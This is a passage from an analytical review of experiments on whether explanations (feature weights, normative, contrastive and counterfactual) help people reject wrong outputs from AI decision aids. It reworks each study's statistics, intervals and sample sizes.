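The result for rejecting wrong outputs matters most here, and it is also the least precise. For feature weights, the logarithm of the odds ratio was 0.35, with a standard error of 0.44. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

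0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.44 = −0.51 to 1.21

Turning these logarithms back into odds ratios gives about 0.6 and 3.4.

To see how wide the interval is, suppose the students caught half of the wrong outputs when they had no explanation. (The paper does not give the actual rate.) Each display had 48 wrong outputs, two for each of 24 students, so they would have caught 24. The best estimate for feature weights would then be about 28, but the data would be compatible with anything from 18, a serious harm, to 37, a large benefit.

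Most of this uncertainty comes from the design. If students catch half of the errors with both displays and every judgement is independent, the standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of 8/n, where n is the number of wrong outputs per display. With 48 wrong outputs, it is 0.41, almost as large as the 0.44 in the experiment, so more careful students or a cleaner screen could not have made the estimate much more precise. The table applies the same formula to larger numbers of wrong outputs, again with 24 participants. Its last column shows how far the hit rate with an explanation could plausibly lie from 50% if the observed hit rates for the two displays were equal.

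| Wrong outputs per person, per display | Total per display | Standard error | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Hit rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 2.2 | 31% to 69% |
| 4 | 96 | 0.29 | 0.57 to 1.8 | 36% to 64% |
| 8 | 192 | 0.20 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 40% to 60% |
| 20 | 480 | 0.13 | 0.78 to 1.3 | 44% to 56% |

If feature weights multiply the odds of catching an error by 1.43, an experiment would need about 510 wrong outputs per display, or roughly 21 per student, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To keep the aid right five times out of six, each student would then need about 128 trials with each display, more than 500 in all. The students took an average of four and a half hours over two days to complete 48 trials. These numbers are rough because judgements by the same person are not independent, but they show why it is hard to measure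 how well people catch the errors of a mostly reliable aid. More participants, more errors or fewer displays would all help.

The estimates for correct outputs are more precise because there were five times as many of them. Students had somewhat higher odds of accepting a correct output when they saw feature weights, with an odds ratio of 1.61. Equivalently, the odds of a false alarm fell by about 38%, with an interval from a 62% fall to a 4% rise. The estimates for both hits and false alarms therefore favored feature weights, as expected if feature weights improve sensitivity. The logarithms of the two odds ratios, 0.35 and 0.47, add up to 0.82, which is a rough counterpart of the change in d′. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this sum is about 0.51, so the result is still compatible with no improvement.

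Rajabiyazdi and her co-authors concluded that they had found no evidence for the common belief that showing a decision aid's rationale improves reliance and performance. That is a fair summary of the results, but it doesn't mean they found evidence against the belief. They acknowledge that the simplified model may have hidden a benefit, and wonder whether complex machine-learning models suit controlled experiments at all. The first concern seems right, because students working with only five features and a fixed procedure needed an explanation less than someone facing the original 68 features would have.

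### Adding a contrast to the normal range

Rajabiyazdi (2023) writes in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, the slides for a talk, that experimenters have successfully used the platform to study explainable AI ever since the null result. *Human Performance Consequences of Normative and Contrastive Explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) covers the same field of work. Its 24 participants used a machine-learning aid to maintain a hydraulic system.

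Gentile reports that normative explanations lowered decision time and workload, and that adding contrastive explanations also improved people's ability to tell correct estimates from incorrect ones. The second finding is the most direct support for contrastive explanations in this kind of work, because it addresses both whether people can tell when the aid is wrong and whether to add a contrast to a display that already shows what is normal.

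His summary describes these results only in words, without effect sizes, intervals, the number of wrong outputs or the aid's reliability. These details can't be inferred from the 2021 experiment, because the later one may have used a different mix of correct and wrong outputs. If participants again saw only two wrong outputs with each display, the hit rates would be as uncertain as before, and a clear gain in discrimination would have to be large or come mainly from how participants judged the correct outputs.

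The 2023 finding makes it plausible that contrastive explanations help people catch errors, but we would need hit rates to confirm it. A higher d′ doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught more errors, since Omar had a higher d′ than Ruth even though they caught the same number.

It also matters which displays the experimenters compared. Suppose normative explanations raised d′ by 0.3 over no explanation, normative and contrastive explanations together raised it by 0.5, and each comparison between two displays had a standard error of 0.2. Only the combined display would differ significantly from no explanation. But the gain from adding the contrast would be 0.2, or one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Gentile's wording suggests that the contrast itself made the difference. To judge how strong the evidence for that is, a reader would need the results of a direct comparison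 between the combined display and the normative one.

The benefit could also come mostly from the extra information rather than the contrast. Adding the normal pump's flow range to the leaking pump's gives the mechanic both a foil and a second set of numbers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by instead adding something equally long without a foil, such as the pressure range that leaking pumps usually show. If that helped as much as the flow range for normal pumps, contrast would explain little of the benefit. The distinction matters less to a designer who only wants a better screen, since the second range would be worth adding either way.

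Discrimination also improved when people saw both explanations, so they probably did not save time just by accepting whatever the aid reported. Gentile credits normative explanations alone with saving time and effort but not with improving discrimination, so people who saw only those may have checked just as well in less time, or they may have checked less.

The two experiments don't really conflict, because the 2021 results were too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as any that the later experiment is likely to have found. The 2021 students could also verify the weights, so there is little reason to attribute the difference in results to people finding ranges, which are facts about pumps, easier to check than weights and rules, which are facts about the aid.

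### Adding a counterfactual

In the 2025 experiment, published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson added counterfactual explanations to the normative and contrastive ones and gave another 24 people the same hydraulic diagnosis task. Gentile reports that counterfactuals reduced false alarms and might also reduce decision time and workload, though he advises caution about these benefits. In the heading of his summary, he calls the improvements in reliance "minor".

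The summary does not define "false alarm", which could mean at least three things in a task like this one. Whether this result bears on catching errors depends on which meaning he intends.

| Meaning of "false alarm" | What a reduction would show |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct output | People waste fewer correct outputs. They may catch more errors, fewer, or the same number. |
| Accepting a wrong output | People catch more errors. |
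| Reporting a fault in a sound component | It depends on what the aid had reported. |

The first meaning fits both a checker whose job is to detect the aid's errors and the 2023 summary, which refers to distinguishing correct from incorrect estimates. But researchers also use the second, as in *Beyond AI advice*. By that definition, the 2025 result would be direct evidence that counterfactuals reduce overreliance.

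The third meaning comes from maintenance, where a false alarm is often a warning about a machine that has no fault. Suppose the pump has no fault. The mechanic can raise a false alarm by agreeing with the aid when it wrongly reports a leak, or by overruling the aid when it correctly reports "normal". A count of false alarms in this sense would mix missed errors with rejections of correct outputs.

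On the first meaning, fewer false alarms could even go with fewer errors caught. Take Ruth, who rejected 62.5% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, for a d′ of 1.16. Suppose a counterfactual explanation makes her more willing to accept outputs in general, so that her false-alarm rate falls to 10%, but leaves her d′ where it was. Her new hit rate follows from the formula for d′:

z(hit rate) = 1.16 + z(0.10) = 1.16 − 1.28 = −0.12

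This corresponds to a hit rate of about 45%. She would halve her false alarms but catch, on average, between three and four of the eight errors instead of five. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, the usual measures of performance and reliance don't reveal this kind of shift.

Counterfactuals could plausibly have that unwanted effect. A reading far from the switching point may reassure the mechanic, which prevents needless rejections but also hides errors like those caused by the blocked inlet and the faulty meter. A reading very close to the switching point may instead prompt a second look. Which effect is stronger would depend on the errors in the experiment, which the summary does not describe.

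The 2025 experiment suggests that counterfactual explanations may slightly improve some aspect of how people rely on an aid. It does not establish that people caught more wrong outputs, and the evidence that they saved time is too tentative to show that they caught them faster.

### Explanations tested only in combination

Judging by their titles and summaries, the last two experiments tested explanations in combination, first adding a contrastive explanation to the normative one and then adding a counterfactual explanation to both. Even the full results could show only what each added explanation contributes to that particular screen, not how well people would do with it alone or whether a counterfactual would be a better addition than a contrast.

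How much an explanation helps can depend heavily on what is already on the screen. Suppose people catch four errors in eight when they see only a normal range, and six when they also see either a contrast or a counterfactual. If both explanations help mainly by showing that a reading is borderline, people who see both might still catch six. An experimenter would then find that whichever explanation was added last made no difference. Such overlap is likely when a diagnosis depends on a single reading, as in the pump example.

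An explanation can also seem more useful when it is shown with others than it would be alone. A mechanic who sees only that the diagnosis would change at a flow of 8.38 may not know how to interpret that number. A mechanic who also sees the ranges for leaking and normal pumps can tell that 8.38 falls where they overlap and that the case is close. If counterfactuals did reduce false alarms in 2025, they may have done so only because the other explanations were present, and a designer who replaced the ranges with a counterfactual could lose the benefit.

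Experimenters can avoid the problem by testing explanations separately as well as together. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023) describes a game in which people chose plants to feed a pack of aliens to make it grow. At intervals, one group learned which choice would have given a better result, another learned which would have given a worse one, a third received both kinds of counterfactual, and a fourth received neither. This design allows a comparison of each explanation alone with the two together, but the players were learning how to succeed and had no aid's output to reject, so their results would not show whether the explanations help people detect errors. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated two other things that displays often combine, additional information and a recommendation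 about what to decide.

The 2021 maintenance experiment also had this structure, since it showed weights and rules separately and together. For rejecting wrong outputs, the log odds ratios were 0.35 for weights, 0.26 for rules and 0.35 for both. If the two effects had added up, the combined figure would have been 0.61. The shortfall of 0.26 might mean that weights and rules overlap, but its standard error is about 0.62, assuming that each display's results are about equally precise and independent of the others. The design was suitable for testing whether they overlap, but the experiment had too few wrong outputs to tell.

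This kind of design does have one advantage when errors are scarce. An experimenter can estimate the average effect of feature weights by pooling the two displays that included them and comparing these with the two that did not, which puts 96 wrong outputs on each side. On the same assumptions, the odds ratio is then about 1.25, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.3. That interval is still wide, but narrower than the 0.6 to 3.4 from the comparison with no explanation.

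Testing normative, contrastive and counterfactual explanations in every combination would take eight displays. With eight wrong outputs per person, each participant would see only one error per display. A smaller experiment could keep the normal range on every screen and use four displays: the range alone, the range with a contrast, the range with a counterfactual, and all three. This would show which addition helps people more and whether someone who already has one of them gains anything from the other, but not how a counterfactual performs without a range.

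## Counterfactual explanations shown with wrong advice

The 2025 maintenance experiment did not establish whether counterfactuals help people reject wrong outputs. Researchers have also shown counterfactuals beside wrong or biased advice in four other tasks: scoring stroke patients' exercises, approving loans, forecasting crime and choosing between job applicants. These experiments compared counterfactuals with feature importance, other kinds of explanation or no explanation, but not with a normative explanation, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether counterfactuals help people reject wrong outputs.

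### Therapists and students judging stroke exercises

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the largest benefit. The participants were seven therapists, with an average of about 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with no experience of it. Each participant watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, scored the quality of the movement, then saw the aid's score with an explanation and gave a final score. The correct score was the one an expert therapist had given without seeing any AI output.

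Each participant made eight decisions with each of two displays. The first was a feature-importance chart of the three measurements that had counted most towards the aid's score. The second added counterfactuals in words to the same kind of chart, so the experiment did not test counterfactuals alone. In one example, the aid gave a 2, for a full range of motion. According to the text, it would have given a 0, for a limited range, if two values for shoulder and elbow movement had dropped to 0.65 and 0.19.

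With each display, five of the eight outputs were wrong. Lee and Chew picked the cases to study overreliance, and the aid was normally much more accurate. On patients left out of its training, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) averaged 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for detecting unnecessary movements of other joints.

### What the 21% figure measures

According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. The counts in the paper show that this figure is actually a gain of 21 percentage points in overall accuracy, across wrong and correct outputs combined. The 17 participants made 136 decisions with each display, and they made 29 more right decisions (21% of 136) when they saw counterfactuals. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much less often people accepted wrong outputs, either as a relative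 reduction or in percentage points.

The effect on overreliance alone was larger. The table shows the two kinds of output separately, using Lee and Chew's counts for each group.

| With counterfactuals added | Therapists | Students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rejections of wrong outputs | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Rise in hit rate (percentage points) | 31 | 56 | 46 |
| Extra rejections of correct outputs | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
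| Rise in false-alarm rate (percentage points) | 29 | 13 | 20 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

Overreliance therefore fell by 46 percentage points. The relative fall was at least 46%, because people could have accepted at most 100% of the 85 wrong outputs with the first display.

These effects are very large, and another result in the same paper gives reason to doubt them. Participants gave a first score before seeing the aid's, so Lee and Chew could also measure how much wrong outputs worsened people's own judgements. With feature importance, the therapists' F1 score, here out of 100, fell by 8.6 points and the students' by 18.0. With counterfactuals added, the falls were 2.8 and 14.0. The counterfactuals therefore reduced the fall by about 6 points for therapists and 4 for students, which is hard to reconcile with students rejecting 28 more wrong outputs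 out of 50.

One possible reason is that participants already did better on the cases in the counterfactual display before they saw the aid's score. The counts compare only final answers, so that earlier advantage would look like an effect of the explanation. Lee and Chew counterbalanced the tasks, which should have limited the problem, but it is hard to balance cases well across 17 people. Some people may also have replaced a wrong score with another wrong one, which would count as catching an error without improving accuracy. Both measures favour counterfactuals, but the benefit could be anywhere from a few points to nearly half of the wrong outputs.

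### Better judgement or more rejections

Experts and laypeople (the students) seem to have responded differently. With either display, wrong outputs hurt the students more than the experts, as one would expect, since the students had less knowledge to check the aid against. By the counts, the students also gained more from the counterfactuals. Most of their extra rejections were of wrong outputs, which suggests they got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

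The therapists' hit rate rose by 31 points and their false-alarm rate by 29. If they had rejected 40% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones with feature importance, they would have rejected 71% and 49% with counterfactuals, and their d′ would have been about 0.6 with both displays. In that case, the counterfactuals would have made the therapists more likely to reject outputs but no better at telling when the aid was wrong. This is only a possibility, because there were just seven therapists and 21 correct outputs per display.

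Whether extra rejections are worthwhile depends on how often the aid errs. When five outputs in eight are wrong, even someone who rejects everything makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. Suppose instead that only one output in six is wrong, and that the counterfactuals raise the hit rate by 46 points and the false-alarm rate by 20, as in the table. In 120 outputs, people would catch about 9 more of the 20 errors but reject about 20 more of the 100 correct outputs. Overall accuracy would fall by nearly 9 points, though the extra rejections could still be worthwhile if a missed error is serious enough.

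The large share of errors also helps explain why both groups generally performed worse with the aid than alone, whichever explanation they saw, although there was one marginal improvement among the therapists. People who move towards mostly wrong advice tend to lose accuracy. Lee and Chew did not report results for the aid's score shown without an explanation, so the comparison with working alone mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the advice.

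Participants rated their trust in the aid at 74 out of 100 when they saw feature importance and 45 when they saw counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower score closer to the aid's actual accuracy, since it was right in only 37.5% of the cases. But any display that lowered trust would have looked better calibrated with an aid this inaccurate. If the aid had been right five times out of six, the higher score would have been closer to its accuracy.

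Counterfactuals did not appear to save time. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with them and 57 seconds without, across correct and wrong outputs combined.

This experiment bears on normative explanations because both displays included a chart comparing the patient's affected side with the unaffected side, which shows how that patient normally moves. When the aid reports a full range of motion, the unaffected side is an example of the reported output, much like a normative explanation. When the aid reports a limited range, the unaffected side is an example of the foil instead. Participants therefore already had something like a norm on the screen, and adding counterfactuals still seems to have helped. The evidence is only suggestive, since the comparison came from one patient's other arm rather than a range drawn from many patients.

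### Relying more on correct loan predictions

Counterfactuals helped in a different way in the loan experiment mentioned earlier, from *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). The 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications after practising on eight others. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: feature importance, a rule, three similar applications from the training data, or three counterfactuals. Each counterfactual showed the application with highlighted changes that would have reversed the prediction.

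Three of the eight predictions were wrong, although the screen showed the AI's accuracy as 83%, its score on test data. Cau and Spano report that participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but these explanations improved overall accuracy. When the AI was correct, they also increased reliance on it and made the task feel easier.

The gain in accuracy could come entirely from people rejecting fewer correct predictions. Five of the eight predictions are correct, so accepting 80% of those instead of 70% would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points, even if people caught no more errors. With that increase in acceptance, overall accuracy would be no lower than before even if the share of errors they caught fell by 16 points. In the summary of their results, Cau and Spano tie the benefit to correct predictions and do not mention a fall in overreliance, so the summary supports using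 counterfactuals to avoid needless rejections but not to catch errors.

The result of the 2025 maintenance experiment was similar, if "false alarm" there means rejecting a correct output. But in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment, people rejected more correct outputs when they saw counterfactuals. The other information on the screen might explain the difference. The loan applicants' files came with a reassuring accuracy figure of 83%, while Lee and Chew's participants mostly saw scores that conflicted with the expert's.

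The AI's confidence may also have made errors harder to catch. People relied more on high-confidence predictions, but two of the four were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence predictions. Cau and Spano had balanced the cases this way for the experiment. Every group that had the AI saw the confidence figures, so they can't explain a difference between explanations, but people shown a counterfactual also saw this misleading signal.

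An effect on errors would have been hard to detect in any case. If the groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, who judged 144 wrong predictions in total. If two such groups each caught half of the errors, the rough formula used for the 2021 maintenance experiment, which tested feature weights and decision rules, would give an interval for the odds ratio of about 0.6 to 1.6. That is narrower than the intervals from that experiment, but still compatible with one group catching anywhere from 39% to 61% of the errors while the other caught half.

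In this experiment, the comparison between counterfactuals and similar applications comes closest to the comparison with normative explanations. If the AI made the same prediction for all three similar applications, a participant could see some examples of applications with that prediction. But the software chose them because they resembled the present application, so they would not show whether the present one was unusual for its prediction. In the pump example, a mechanic checking the pump with the blocked inlet would see other pumps with very low flow and might not realise that most leaking pumps have a higher flow.

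*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactuals giving an interval of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those giving a single value did not. For the pump, an interval might tell the mechanic that any flow from 8.38 to 9.0 would have changed the diagnosis. More reliance isn't always an improvement, so this result does not show that people would catch more errors. *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) did not test responses to wrong advice either, because participants wrote the counterfactuals themselves to train the aid and no choice had a correct answer. The participants were 44 students and university employees deciding how an aircraft should avoid bad weather.

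### Forecasts of reoffending

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared counterfactuals with feature importance in a much larger group of 559 people recruited online. Each participant saw the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each one was to commit another crime before trial.

One group saw only the profiles, and a second also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the profiles, the score and an explanation. For two of these, the explanation was feature importance, which one group saw for every input and the other saw only for the strongest influence in each direction. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which were three altered versions of the profile that would have switched the model's classification between high risk and lower risk. "Diverse" counterfactuals could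 change any of the model's six inputs, while "selective" ones could change only age, number of earlier convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

Participants gave forecasts instead of accepting or rejecting an output, so the experiment has no hits or false alarms. Ibrahim and colleagues scored each forecast with this formula:

score = 1 − (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. The "gain" in the table is how far each group moved from the average score of people without the model towards the model's score of 0.80.

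| What participants saw | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score without explanation | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Feature importance, all inputs | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Feature importance, strongest inputs | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

No explanation significantly improved on the unexplained risk score, and the two counterfactual groups had the smallest gains.

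The results differed when Ibrahim and her co-authors looked only at the model's errors, which were defendants it rated high risk who did not reoffend and defendants it rated lower who did. In these cases, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better forecasts than people who saw the score without an explanation. No other explanation had a significant effect. The paper does not report what share of cases were errors. This is evidence that some counterfactuals help when advice is wrong, but not that they help more than feature importance, because the analysis compared each explanation only with the score alone.

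The improvement could also come from following the model less in general. Suppose the model gives a defendant a risk of 0.8, and a participant who would otherwise have agreed lowers the forecast to 0.6. If the defendant doesn't reoffend, the participant's score rises from 0.36 to 0.64. If the defendant does reoffend, it falls from 0.96 to 0.84. Someone who moved every forecast towards the middle would therefore score better on the model's errors without recognising any of them, and worse on the other cases. If four in five of these defendants reoffend, the participant's average score falls by 0.04. The diverse counterfactual group's smaller overall gain is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

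One result suggests that people in this group did recognise how good the model was. Their ratings of its accuracy tracked the accuracy of the scores they had seen, which was not true of any other group. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran five tests of this sort on each of five groups. One test gave a positive result in every group. The other four tests gave only two positive results out of 20, and chance alone would produce about one.

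Forecasting errors also differ from a wrong pump diagnosis. A defendant with a 30% chance of reoffending will sometimes reoffend, and a low score then counts as an error even if it was the best possible forecast. No explanation can help people catch such an error, so an experiment on forecasts may understate how much explanations could help a mechanic catch a wrong diagnosis.

The participants' comments show how they used the counterfactuals. One participant noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile charges, and concluded that the algorithm was "off base". The mechanic who knows that one degree of oil temperature should not matter is making the same kind of check. Another participant usually lowered the forecast when a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped. Others ignored the altered profiles because they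 were too different from the real one. The software had generated these profiles at random and for variety, so a distant profile didn't mean that only a large change would alter the model's answer.

None of this is direct evidence about normative explanations. The feature importance displays showed what pushed a score above or below the model's average for all defendants, not what defendants with a high score are normally like.

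### A bias that almost nobody noticed

A series of recommendations can be wrong as a whole even when each one looks reasonable. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people recruited online to act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each pair. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI, then 20 alone again. After removing careless responses, they analysed data from 294 people.

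In the middle phase, 14 of the 20 pairs had a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man for half of the groups and the woman for the other half. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a counterfactual, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

At the end, only 8 of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias. More people probably noticed it, because the question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the AI tool. Kuhl and Bush do not say how many of the eight had seen counterfactuals, so the figure does not show whether counterfactuals made the bias easier or harder to see. They do report that participants followed the AI about equally often with and without counterfactuals, with group averages between 63% and 75%.

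Taken together, the recommendations were strong evidence of bias. An AI with no gender preference would choose the man in all 14 mixed-gender pairs about one time in 16,000. But participants could see this only if they thought to tally the recommendations by gender. The pairs also differed in ethnicity, position on the screen and four scores, and six same-gender pairs interrupted the sequence. Fifty-one participants tried to work out the AI's rule. Some thought it gave extra weight to education or soft skills, and others thought it preferred the candidate on the left.

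A counterfactual for a single case directs attention away from such a tally. It names a feature on which the rejected candidate did score lower, which looks like a sufficient reason. The explanation for the next case may name a different feature that looks just as sufficient, and neither explanation prompts the reader to compare the two cases. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo found that committing to one contrast makes other patterns harder to discover, so naming a feature might even narrow the search, though the hiring experiment did not test this.

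More basically, the explanations in this experiment were false. In mixed-gender pairs the algorithm always chose the favoured gender, so a higher education score would not have changed the recommendation. The AI would have recommended candidate B if the candidates' genders had been swapped, and giving participants that true counterfactual would have exposed the bias in a single case. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss a bias when explanations leave out the feature responsible for it, but it does not show that counterfactuals cannot reveal bias.

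Individual recommendations could also be wrong. The two candidates' total scores were equal on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the AI probably recommended the weaker candidate in a fair number of pairs. Kuhl and Bush did not analyse whether people rejected those recommendations more often, which would have been a more direct test of whether people catch errors.

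Kuhl and Bush found an unexpected effect in the last phase, when participants again chose without the AI. This analysis covered the 130 people who had judged pairs with equal totals both before and after using the AI. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that counterfactuals may have made people implicitly aware of the bias, so that they overcorrected. If so, the awareness came too late to help, because these participants had followed the biased recommendations about as often as the others.

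The experiment compared counterfactual explanations with no explanation, so it provides no evidence about normative ones. One reason to test normative explanations is that they summarise many cases. A summary of the candidates the AI usually recommends would have revealed the bias if it included gender, but would have hidden it, as the counterfactuals did, if it covered only the four scores.

### Why judges may set counterfactuals aside

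All of these experiments assume that people consider a counterfactual relevant to their decision. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) studied how judges respond to counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges objected that something that hadn't happened gave them no reason to change their decision. For example, the tool might rate a defendant with two earlier convictions as high risk and explain that it would have given a lower rating to someone with none, but the judge has to decide about the defendant with two.

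This is a version of the earlier objection that counterfactuals describe the model and not the world. A judge could still use a counterfactual to find a flaw in the tool, as did the participant who noticed the odd effect of juvenile charges. But that requires the judge to check the tool as well as decide the case, and a judge who already treats the rating as one opinion among several may see little reason to check it.

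People who are not judges have raised this objection too. One online participant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues ignored the counterfactuals because they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently, but not why it decided as it did. A normative explanation would avoid this complaint because it describes real defendants who received the same rating, though a judge could still object that those defendants were other people.

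## Contrastive explanations compared with explanations of one option

A contrastive explanation avoids part of the judges' objection because it doesn't ask anyone to imagine different facts. In the 2023 maintenance experiment, participants were better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones when the explanation included a contrast with a normal range. Other researchers have tested contrastive explanations in experiments involving drawings, insulin doses, exercise plans, mazes and robots. Participants could reject wrong advice only in the insulin and exercise experiments, and only the exercise experiment compared a contrast with an explanation of a single option.

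### Avocados, pears and potatoes

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook tested two kinds of explanation in QuickDraw, a program that tries to recognise people's drawings. When the program failed to recognise a drawing of an avocado, for example, the normative explanation showed other people's drawings of avocados, while the comparative explanation showed similar drawings of other things, such as pears or potatoes. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), the explanations affected people's ratings of the program only when it had got the drawing wrong.

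The normative drawings showed what was normal for the object the person had meant to draw, which was the correct answer, rather than for the program's output. Suppose a pump has a worn valve and the aid reports a leak. A QuickDraw-style explanation would show the mechanic the usual readings for worn valves. That would be very useful, but the designer would already have to know that the aid was wrong. QuickDraw could do this because it was a game with a known answer. Its result is therefore little evidence about the effect of showing a normal range for whatever diagnosis the aid gives.

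The comparative drawings are closer to something a designer could give someone checking the aid's answers. *EUCA* (2021), which proposes a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, calls them counterfactual examples. They are better described as contrastive, because they were real drawings of other objects rather than altered versions of the person's own.

### Insulin advice that was wrong a third of the time

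van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations of advice that was sometimes wrong. Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes, in which patients must take insulin and adjust the dose to their circumstances. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature, and a fictitious aid advised a higher or lower dose than usual.

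One group saw rules that were both contrastive and counterfactual. For example, the aid advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. A second group saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which the alternative had been correct. A third group saw no explanation.

In the first of two experiments, each with 45 people, the aid was always right. Participants practised on 18 situations, then predicted the aid's advice in 30 new ones and named the deciding factor in each. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions. The rules also made people feel they understood the aid better, but this feeling was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice.

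In the second experiment, the aid was right only two thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct rules called for a higher dose at temperatures above 26 degrees, but the aid applied this rule only above 31. Participants received feedback on 18 practice decisions and then made 30 more. Both groups with explanations followed the advice significantly more often than the group without. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but these differences were not significant.

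van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow advice more often even when it was incorrect. Their measure counted every time someone followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong, so it doesn't show this directly. The invented figures below show two ways in which people could follow the advice in 24 cases instead of 20.

| | Correct advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Total followed (of 30) | Right decisions (of 30) |
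|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| Explanation persuades people regardless | 16 | 8 | 24 | 18 |
| Explanation persuades people only when the advice is correct | 18 | 6 | 24 | 22 |

If the explanations had persuaded people only when the advice was correct, accuracy would have risen as much as the rate at which people followed the advice. The explanations had a large effect on that rate but a small effect on accuracy, so the actual result is probably closer to the second row. With about 15 people in each group, it is hard to say how close.

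Participants could in principle have used the rules to catch the aid's errors, because the rules showed which thresholds it used. Someone who knew that heat starts to matter at 26 degrees could see that a threshold of 31 was too high. But participants had to work out the correct thresholds from 18 practice cases, each with three factors, and several complained that the explanations didn't give a reason why a factor mattered. In Fok and Weld's terms, they had a claim they could not easily verify. The past examples helped even less, because they showed that similar advice had once been correct, which is a reason to accept the advice.

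The contrastive explanations were more persuasive than no explanation, but an explanation of the chosen dose alone might have been just as persuasive.

### Predicting the answer a person would have given

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) made the comparison the insulin experiment lacked. They recruited 628 participants online, who read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups.

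A unilateral explanation would list everything in favour of the AI's choice. In the contrastive explanation, the participant reads that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, but that the AI suggests pilates, which does more for flexibility. Resistance training is the foil, a prediction of what the participant would choose.

To make these predictions, the researchers collected choices from online workers who had no AI to help them. They then fitted a model that scores each exercise by how well it suits the person, with a weight for each consideration:

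score = sum of (weight × fit)

A second set of weights came from the rankings of an expert in human movement. The invented figures below show how the two sets can favour different exercises.

| Consideration | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Expert's weight | Laypeople's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle building | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Indoor exercise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
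| **Score with expert's weights** | 4 | 3 | | |
| **Score with laypeople's weights** | 3.5 | 4 | | |

The AI suggests pilates because it scores highest with the expert's weights, and the foil is resistance training because it scores highest with the laypeople's weights. The system then uses the expert's weights to compare the two exercises on each consideration. Pilates scores 1 lower on muscle building, 2 higher on flexibility and the same on indoor exercise. The explanation therefore presents muscle building as an advantage of resistance training, gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates, and omits the indoor setting. GPT-4, a language model, put the result into sentences and added background facts, such as why pilates makes people more flexible.

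Participants chose exercises for five people without the AI, then for 14 people with whatever support their group received, then for another five without it. The table gives the results, adjusted for how well each participant did at the start.

| Support during the 14 decisions | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Suggestion with unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
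| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

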